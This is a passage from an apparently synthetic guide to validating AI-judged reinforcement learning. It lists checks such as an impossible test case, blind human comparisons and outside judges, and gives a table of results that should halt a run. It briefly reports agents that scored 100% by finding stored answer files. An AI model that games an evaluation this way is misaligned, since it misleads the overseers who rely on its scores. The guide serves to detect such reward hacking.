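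2. Include a test case that no honest answer can pass. Wahi's agents once scored 100% on a set that contained such a case by accident, because they had found the stored answers. Without access to those files, they scored 68.1%.
3. Score the first and last policies with the first and last judges.
4. Measure accuracy on held-out questions with known answers. If there are none, use faults that a program can count, such as repetition, alongside the human comparisons below.
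5. Have judges from other companies compare the first and last policies, with and without the rubric.
6. Have people compare the same policies blind.
7. Test the final judge on fresh human labels.
8. Run the controls with several seeds, then repeat the most important comparison with a policy from another family.

The first five checks, and a small version of the sixth, are also worth doing at saved checkpoints during a long run. These results should stop it:

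| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| The policy passes the impossible case | Discard the scores and find the leak |
| The judge's outputs increasingly fail to parse | Fix the software or prompt, then rescore the saved answers |
| The reward rises but held-out accuracy falls by more than its margin of error | Return to the checkpoint with the best accuracy |
| Outside judges prefer the new policy, but people clearly prefer the old one | Stop using those judges to choose checkpoints, and look for a shared bias |
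| On fresh labelled pairs, the judge does little better than guessing | Freeze the policy until the judge is reliable again |
| A frozen judge does as well at the same cost | Stop updating the judge and continue with the frozen one |
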